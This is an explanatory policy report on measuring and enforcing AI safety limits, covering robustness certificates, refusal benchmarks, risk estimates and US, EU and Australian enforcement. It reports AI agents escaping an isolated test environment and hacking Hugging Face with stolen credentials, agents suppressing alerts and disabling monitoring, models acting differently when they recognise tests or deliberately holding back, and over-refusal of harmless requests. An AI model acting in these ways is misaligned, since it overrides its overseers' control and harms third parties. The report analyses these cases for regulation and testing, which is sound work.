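The first row comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they matched the death rate of American drivers in 2013. The minimum of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. After one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Even a car twice as safe as the limit requires would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 275 million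 miles without a death.

It takes much longer to show that a car is slightly better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 per cent lower death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a 20 per cent improvement in the injury rate would show up after 161 million miles.

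By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's minimum. This doesn't establish the death rate, because Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. But its cars had about three crashes that caused either, where human drivers would have had about 58, and a difference that large is easy to detect.

RAND's reasoning assumes that the vehicle and its pattern of use don't change, according to the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). If a regulator restarted the mileage count after every major software update, a fleet that drove 20 million miles a month would need nearly 14 months for each version. Outsiders also need to know the mileage. Companies must report crashes to the American government but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash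 less often than people*, although Waymo publishes its mileage.

### Why testing can't reach one in a billion

Because no manufacturer can test an aircraft for three billion hours before selling it, engineers test parts that fail more often and combine the results. The vision system described earlier gives a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor misses one error in 10,000. Using the 3/p rule, engineers could check the first figure with 300,000 hours of testing and the second with 30,000 deliberately introduced errors.

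Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ only if the failures are independent. To stay at 10⁻⁹, the monitor may miss at most 1 in 10,000 of the vision system's failures, including any that also disable the monitor. Showing this would require the monitor to catch about 30,000 naturally occurring vision failures without missing any. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take about 3 billion hours of operation. Engineers can speed this up by causing failures deliberately, for instance by cutting the power, but they can cause only the failures they have thought of. A claim of 10⁻⁹ therefore always depends partly on an argument about the design.

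### A statistical certificate for neural networks

Levy and Perl propose a statistical shortcut for use once an authority has fixed the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, such as how much glare a camera must handle. The tester measures how close the network comes to failing on a modest number of samples, then uses those measurements to estimate how often it fails within that range.

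The method for a single input comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*. For an image classifier it has four steps:

1. Take a picture and make about 1,000 randomly altered copies within the permitted range.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula and check again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
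4. Use the average and the spread of the scores to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence, such as 60 per cent.

In one example, the average score was 0.499 and the standard deviation was 0.059. A score of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so roughly 4 per cent of altered copies would produce a confident wrong answer. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method by averaging the results over many pictures of the same category and adding a margin of error.

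The method is quick and doesn't require access to the network's internal workings. It can also show differences between categories that don't appear in an overall average. Levy and Katz found a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for pictures of cats and 0.6 per cent for trucks. They suggest that a system for reading road signs could have a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

Levy and Perl report that the method's estimates came within 1 per cent of the true values, but that isn't accurate enough to test a very low limit. The evidence comes from *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), which compared the estimates with exact results for six small networks whose true failure rates ranged from 11 to 95 per cent. The estimates were off by up to one percentage point, which is ten million times a limit of 10⁻⁹. The exact method didn't finish within 24 hours on any of the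 five aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the comparison, so it couldn't confirm the estimates for those.

Another problem is that the method depends on the scores being normally distributed, in a bell curve. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13 per cent of the pictures produced such scores before rescaling. With rescaling, the method gave a result for 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. The network may well be least reliable on the pictures without a result.

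For language models tested with random typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after rescaling, although the estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of the exact result. Levy and Perl suggest that testers could switch to a related range of inputs where the scores are closer to normal, such as text with some words replaced by similar ones. But that test wouldn't measure how a model handles typing errors, which users would still make.

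Even scores that pass the check can be misleading when failure rates are very low. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the average, but 1,000 samples seldom include anything much beyond three. Suppose one altered picture in a million confuses the network for some unrelated reason. A sample of 1,000 would include no such picture 99.9 per cent of the time, yet the true failure rate would be at least 1,000 times the one-in-a-billion limit. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

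### The braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with the camera network of an automatic emergency braking system. They set a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The tester collects pictures in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, adds these disturbances and estimates the failure rate. The certificate must also include an upper bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. They say that a developer can calculate in advance how many samples are needed, but they don't calculate the number themselves.

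For scores between 0 and 1, a margin of error t and a chance a of exceeding it, the number is

n = ln(1/a) / (2t²)

With 99 per cent confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, this gives 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. A computer that processed a million pictures a second would take 73,000 years. If the test counted failures instead, 4.6 billion pictures without an error would be enough, and the same computer could process them in 77 minutes. But the pictures would have to be independent samples of real traffic, not altered copies of a few photographs. The *gRoMA* experiment used 100 photographs per category and accepted a margin of five percentage points.

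The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and the method estimates a rate per picture. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every picture the network got wrong counted as a failure, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per picture would exceed the hourly limit about 100,000 times over. If the brakes failed only when the network missed a pedestrian throughout a dangerous encounter, and the car had one such encounter every 1,000 hours, one miss per million encounters would meet the limit. Levy and Perl's formula weights each condition by how often it occurs, which could convert one rate into the other, but their example gives the weights only as "high", "low" and 1.

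The most serious gap in the test is that it uses only pictures the network already classifies correctly. The network in the *gRoMA* experiment misclassified 6.3 per cent of ordinary test pictures, yet its robustness scores were all above 99.5 per cent, because the method skips the pictures it got wrong. In the braking example, a pedestrian whom the network never detects would not affect the certificate.

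Setting a limit separately from testing compliance with it is still a good idea. An authority could use the method to compare how well two networks perform with a dirty lens, or to check compliance with a limit of several per cent, but not to show that a braking system fails less than once in a billion hours.

### When the tests differ from real use

More trials help only if they resemble the system's actual use. The eye test IDx-DR did worse in the clinic than in the laboratory, and testing it on more laboratory images would not have revealed that.

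Small changes in wording can affect whether a chatbot complies with a harmful request, and *SSP-Bench* (2026) shows a similar effect for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. When the researchers generated a new set of prompts, GPT-4o fell from third to ninth place in the ranking and Grok 4 rose from sixth to third.

A failure rate also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) had two AI models judge the same answers. The judges agreed almost perfectly on which harmless requests a chatbot had refused, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.36 for borderline answers to harmful requests. A regulator that limits harmful answers therefore has to specify the judge as well as the questions.

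Counting refusals avoids some of this disagreement, but refusing often doesn't always mean a model can tell risky requests from harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology questions, the model that was best at telling them apart ranked seventh in how often it refused. Among three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, the one that refused most was the worst at telling them apart.

An average failure rate is also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail on one in 10,000 randomly chosen harmful requests. Someone who automates 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then publish the wording that worked. Skilled testers can search for such weaknesses, but how many they find depends on their ability and time. If they find none, no sample-size formula can set an upper limit on how many others will find.

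A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as TC260's latest safety framework warns. Suppose it breaks a rule in 1 of 100 real tasks but in only 1 of 10,000 tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, the measured rate will be about 6 in 10,000, roughly 17 times too low. More tests of the same kind would make this figure more precise without correcting the error. Testers can replay tasks from real users, compare the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't appear to recognise a test, and keep checking its behaviour after release. These methods reduce the problem, but the comparison could fail if the model hides that it has recognised a test.

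### Tests for dangerous abilities

In a test for a capability threshold, success is the bad result, and repeated failure is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. If a model fails all of 100 attempts at a cyberattack, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent. At that rate, a criminal who made another 100 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

Successes are much more informative than failures. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the British institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 of its runs, which shows with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate under those conditions is at least 78 per cent. GPT-6 Astra solved none of Irregular's most difficult tasks, but this shows only that it couldn't solve them with the tools and time it had.

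A model can fail a test because it refuses, lacks a tool, misunderstands the format or runs out of time. Getting it to show its full ability is called elicitation. Testers can remove the refusals, improve the tools, allow more attempts, let experts guide the model, or train it briefly on similar tasks. Because this training rewards correct answers, it may expose a model that is deliberately holding back. Each of these steps can reveal more ability, but testers can't prove that a determined user won't find a better method.

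The safety margin has to cover what elicitation misses. The hypothetical developer in the section on general-purpose models set the threshold for its top cyber tier at a 20 per cent success rate, and its model succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts. With that few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 22 per cent, so the model might already have reached the tier even without better tools. The attempts also covered only five networks, and more attempts on the same five would reveal little about how the model would perform on others.

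Developers could record how much outsiders improved the scores of earlier models after release and base the margin on that. If users had once tripled a model's success rate, a margin that allows only for doubling would be too small.

Safeguards need large tests too. Under the stricter of its two possible risk thresholds, the same developer could let no more than 0.25 per cent of criminal groups get past its safeguards. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it met this limit, it would need 1,200 groups of testers to try to get past the safeguards, and all of them to fail.

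### What other kinds of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | That no failure exists within a defined set of inputs | Inputs outside the set, and large networks |
| Simulation | How the system handles rare situations that engineers can describe | Situations missing from the simulator |
| Expert estimate | A rough probability where data are lacking | Whether the estimate is right |
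| Safety case | How the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe enough | Errors in the argument |
| Outside evaluation | Whether independent testers reach the same result | Anything the outsiders' tests also miss |

A formal proof is stronger than testing any sample of inputs, because it covers every input in the defined set. But in the worst case, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network, and Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. The tester also needs full access to the network. A typical proof covers every image that differs from one photograph by no more than a small amount per pixel. If the photograph shows a pedestrian, the proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian holding an umbrella.

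Kalra and Paddock recommended alternatives including simulation, tests of specific scenarios, and pilot studies on the road. A simulator can present a child running into the road a million times without endangering anyone, but it can't measure the risk from situations it leaves out. If those situations cause one death per billion miles, even a perfect record over a trillion simulated miles can't show that the car's death rate is lower than that. Engineers can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real traffic, but only for events common enough to count, such as hard braking.

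A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in one argument. Waymo uses one to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and later checks that decision against crash statistics. A safety case might begin with the claim that a robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk in one city. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night and that it stops safely if a sensor fails, and attach test results to each. A reviewer can then see which claims depend on measurements and which on assumptions.

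The argument in a safety case can be wrong, which limits how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose a safety case gives a system's failure rate as once in a billion hours, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the system would fail once in 100,000 hours in that case, the expected rate is at least 0.01 × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the stated figure. To rely on the stated figure, one would need the chance of such a mistake to be far below 1 per cent.

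Outside evaluators are more likely to find such mistakes because they have less to gain from the product's success. They may also try attacks that the developer didn't think of. But small samples are still a problem when the evaluator is independent, and evaluators can test only what they have access to, which depends largely on the law.

### How wide the risk estimates are

Checking whether a limit on harm from misuse has been met requires an estimate of what criminals will do, which testing the model cannot provide. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post by SaferAI, argues that companies accept some level of risk whenever they choose a capability threshold, even if they don't realise it. It describes two imaginary people who disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. One fears an attack that kills more than a million people. The other puts the chance of this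 at about 5 per cent, and it becomes clear only then that they have to decide whether 5 per cent is acceptable.

SaferAI wants companies to build quantitative models that trace each step from an AI system's abilities to the harm, with experts estimating the probabilities that nobody can measure. It cites nuclear power, where early estimates were poor but publishing the methods let outsiders criticise and improve them. AI companies can repeat only part of this process, because experts can test their judgement on common events, such as the number of ransomware attacks next year, but not on very rare ones. If an attack is expected once in 1,000 years, ruling out a higher rate would take about 3,000 years without one.

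Uncertainty grows quickly in the hypothetical developer's estimate, which multiplies the number of criminal groups by three probabilities to get 0.008 severe attacks a year, or one every 125 years. Suppose each of the four numbers could plausibly be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the estimate could be off by about nine times in either direction, giving a range from one attack in 14 years to one in more than 1,100 years. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the range runs from one attack in less than two years to one in about 10,000 years.

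Measuring the safeguards more accurately would help only a little. If the developer reduced that uncertainty from a factor of three to a factor of 1.5, the combined uncertainty would shrink only from a factor of nine to a factor of seven, because the other three numbers would be as uncertain as before. Better information about criminal groups and their targets would help more.

A regulator could still use such an estimate by requiring the upper end of the range, rather than the middle, to stay below the limit. If the errors are independent, the upper end is 0.072 attacks a year, about seven times a limit of one attack in 100 years. To meet that limit, the developer would have to reduce the share of groups that get past its safeguards from 2 per cent to less than 0.3 per cent, and would need more than 1,000 groups of testers to show it had done so.

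## Enforcing the limits

A company that fails or skips a safety test may carry on unless somebody can stop it. Authorities can require anything from publishing a document to taking a product off the market. California's law on frontier models relies mostly on disclosure backed by fines, while the EU can also order changes to a model or remove it from sale.

### From disclosure to refusal of market access

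The tools in this table run roughly from the mildest to the harshest:

| Tool | What the company must do | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policy, test results or incidents | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, that a document is missing, late or false |
| Information request | Answer questions and hand over documents | Usually only that the questions concern a legal duty |
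| Outside audit | Open its records and systems to an examiner | Nothing, if the law requires regular audits |
| Corrective order | Fix a specified fault | That the fault exists and the remedy suits it |
| Fine | Pay | That the company broke a rule, with proof that would survive an appeal |
| Recall | Repair or withdraw a product already in use | That the product is dangerous or breaks a rule |
| Refusal of market access | Keep the product off the market | Nothing, if the company must first prove safety; otherwise, that the product is unsafe |

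Keeping a product off the market is the harshest enforcement tool, but it can be the easiest to use when the product needs approval before sale. A manufacturer needs approval before it sells a driverless vehicle in the EU, so the vehicle stays off the road if the evidence is unclear. AI companies can generally release a model without approval, so an authority that wants to stop them has to prove its case about a product the company knows far better than it does.

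Recall works well for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off for everyone. Recall hardly works for a model that people have downloaded, since their copies will keep running, so an authority has to act before release.

### Proving a breach

NHTSA can prove that a car violates the emergency braking rule by driving it towards a stopped vehicle at a speed the rule covers. If the car touches the vehicle, it fails. Proving that an AI developer didn't take "appropriate" measures is much harder. The authority has to establish what the developer knew, what else it could have done, whether competitors did it and whether it would have helped. The developer holds most of this evidence and can hire experts to dispute every point. It may also release several more models before the case ends.

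A numerical limit is less useful if the rule doesn't specify how to measure compliance. Suppose a law allows a chatbot's safeguards to fail on 5 per cent of harmful requests, and a regulator finds 60 failures in 1,000 attempts. A chatbot exactly at the limit would fail at least 60 times in about 9 per cent of such tests, so the company could blame chance. The regulator would need about 63 failures to rule out compliance at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lawmakers can avoid this argument by applying the limit to the test result itself, as in the braking rule, where one collision is a failure regardless of how the car performs on average.

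Deadlines are even simpler to enforce. If a company has three days to report an incident and takes ten, the date on its report proves the breach. But a company can meet every numerical requirement and still neglect a danger that none of them covers, so a general duty to act responsibly remains useful as a backstop.

### The EU's first actions

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusal to answer an information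 request alone.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) gives the date as 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. The August date is more reliable, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI models. The requests covered safety, security and copyright, with extra questions for makers of models with systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn what companies omit from their answers.

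In November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Starting with questions is sensible because the Commission needs evidence to justify stronger action, and because a false answer would be easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard.

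The Commission has few people to check the answers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three non-profit groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, and to escalate to fines and removal from the market where necessary.

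Spot checks would make good use of a small staff. Suppose a company submits 50 test results and five are false. If the Commission repeated five tests chosen at random, it would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. If it repeated 15, the chance would be 85 per cent. The Commission would need access to the same version of the model and enough computing power to run the tests.

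### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a hard case for these rules because it happened during OpenAI's own testing. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that 700 OpenAI agents compromised the company's systems and hacked into Hugging Face without human direction. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers.

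Few legal duties clearly covered this situation. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July, 12 days before the Commission could enforce anything. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. It defines these by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in at a software company may not qualify.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about each condition. Both laws would have been easier to apply if they had required a report whenever a model gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computers.

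The public therefore learned the details mostly when OpenAI chose to release them. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI later published technical and independent reports.

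Another victim, the Australian government, waited much longer to be told. In June, a prototype OpenAI model broke into a section of an Australian health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

Outsiders also could not force OpenAI to apply its own limits. Days after the announcement, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts thought the attack showed a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI decided for itself when to apply that rating to its next model, Astra.

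### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. Lecher and Boone describe claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The state wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from those practices.

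Bonta calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable". No rule specified how securely OpenAI had to isolate its agents, so the state has to show what a responsible developer would have done. OpenAI replied to Boone that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This could also work as a defence, because a court may hesitate to blame one company for a problem that nobody has solved. The state could answer that a company that can't contain such agents shouldn't run them where they can reach the internet.

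The deception claim may be easier to prove, since the state can compare OpenAI's public promises with its internal records. Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The court would still have to decide whether the promises were specific enough to be false.

The size of any penalty is hard to predict. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the maximum would be $1.75 million. If it counted a misleading statement to a million users as one violation per user, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

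Criminal law is a poor substitute for mandatory safety limits. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow News in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have the same difficulty proving that a developer acted knowingly with any AI agent that chose its own target.

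### Who would set the limit

The incidents gave new urgency to several proposals, which differ most in who would decide how much risk is acceptable:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Strongest tool | Who sets the acceptance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Law; the code is voluntary | Removal from the market | The company, subject to the Commission's review |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Fines and court action | The company |
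| Australian plan | Announced in November 2026; not yet law | "Significant penalties" | Not settled; a new law would set the standards |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Emergency suspension | The company, with a check by a licensed verifier |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Bill in the Senate | Daily fines | A new federal board |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published by mid-September 2026 | Blocking a release | Not settled; the government would judge whether a model is unsafe |

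Australia's plan responds to the June break-in. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security at every stage of development, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator would enforce these duties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. Covering every stage is an improvement on rules that begin at release, but the announcement didn't specify how secure or safe a model must be.

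The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the American bills. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, it would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. This requirement would probably have covered both break-ins. The 72 hours would start when the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company with poor monitoring would get more time. Companies would report to the Commerce Department, and also to law enforcement if lives were in danger, but the reporting clause doesn't require them to tell the victim.

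Under the bill, each developer would name its own risk thresholds. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition could permit a lot of risk. If a model brought $100 billion a year in benefits and had a 1 in 50 annual chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $40 billion a year and the model would pass. For this reason, HSE rejected using cost-benefit analysis as the only test.

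In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. This power would have been useful in July, since it covers models still being tested. But the government would need evidence of a present or impending catastrophic risk, which it might not have until an attack was under way.

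The bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would give the decision to a public body, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that would set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in about seven minutes. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum of $1 million equals 26 minutes of revenue, and its $10 million maximum for defying an emergency order equals more than four hours. Fines for several violations over many days would add up, but a company making more from a model than it paid in fines could treat them as a cost of business, which it couldn't do if the government had the power to suspend the model and used it.

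A third proposal comes from Senate negotiators led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would require companies to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The negotiators were still arguing over who would run the tests. Without a defined threshold, each decision to block a model would become a dispute over what "unsafe" means, which a judge would settle.

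The Schatz–Warner board comes closest to the usual practice in aviation and nuclear power, where a public authority sets the limit. Its weakness is that it would have to write standards for technology that companies understand better than it does. Combining it with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would make sense, because the board could set the limit and the verifiers could check whether each company stayed within it.

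### Auditors and the companies that pay them

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, neither the annual compliance auditor nor the developer may have a financial stake in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The Act also requires verifiers to hold a federal licence, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards.

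Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases. These provisions are stronger than anything in the state laws. But each developer would choose its own verifier, and each verifier would propose its own tests and measures for the government to approve, so a developer could look for the verifier whose tests and measures were easiest to meet.

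The threat of losing a licence is also a weak deterrent when disasters are rare. If a lenient verifier approved a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would have to catch lenient verifiers by repeating some of their work rather than waiting for a disaster.

It would be better for the regulator to assign the verifier and pay it from a fund that all developers contribute to. Pollution control provides good evidence for this. Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 from the Indian state of Gujarat, where some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Others received randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, whose readings the researchers' teams sometimes rechecked. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and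 the factories they audited then polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecking would be more difficult, but the incentives are much the same.

Audits also achieve little if the company can change the standard it is audited against. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. After making a significant change to that framework, the developer has 30 days to publish its reasons, as in California. It could therefore raise a capability threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The verifier might object, but smaller developers wouldn't have one. A simple remedy would be to apply a looser limit only to models whose testing begins after the company has published the change.

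Employees may be the first to notice that a company has broken its rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft of the House bill included whistleblower protections. The July summary from Rep. Trahan's office doesn't mention any.

### Federal and state law

The June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Roll Call (2026) reported that these included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk from frontier models, but leave general laws in place. A suit like California's, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, could therefore probably still go ahead.

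State attorneys general could also enforce the federal rules, but if a state sued a developer and the US Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait. It could resume only if a court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on those violations. An administration friendly to a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case continue unless a judge found the federal one adequate.

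Developers would have at least a year after the law's enactment to publish their frameworks, and longer to hire a verifier. If the state laws lapsed immediately, companies would have fewer duties during that period than they have now. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

### Industry's objections

AI companies don't oppose all regulation. In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. The companies' usual objection is to a patchwork of state rules, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act raise the same objection in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

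This is a reasonable argument for a national standard, but the current patchwork for frontier models is small because New York and Illinois largely copied California. Mills counts 131 state AI laws passed in 2024, but most concern subjects such as deepfakes, hiring tools and privacy, which the FRONTIER Act would mostly leave to the states. A national rule would be better for the public only if it is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces and somebody enforces it.

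OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out has some merit, since other laboratories have had incidents too. But the complaint is a stronger argument for industry-wide rules than for excusing OpenAI. The Commission avoided singling out one company in November by questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Companies also worry that inspections will expose trade secrets and make their models easier to steal. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to work on site and bar them from copying documents. Those precautions seem sufficient for most audits, though an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend an unfavourable report.

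European companies have complained that strict rules could put them behind American and Chinese competitors, according to Mills. The drawbacks depend greatly on the enforcement tool. Reporting an incident within 72 hours takes little effort for a company that already monitors its models, while mistakenly blocking a release could deprive millions of people of a useful product. A power to block releases therefore needs a clear threshold, a short time limit and a quick appeal. Of these safeguards, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have the time limit and the appeal.

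The most serious problem with California's approach is that it may discourage honesty. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including a research report that found more capable models harder to supervise, and other companies may decide to publish less as a result. American aviation partly solves this problem by usually letting pilots avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for incidents that a developer reports on time, and increase it for those that a regulator or a victim discovers first.
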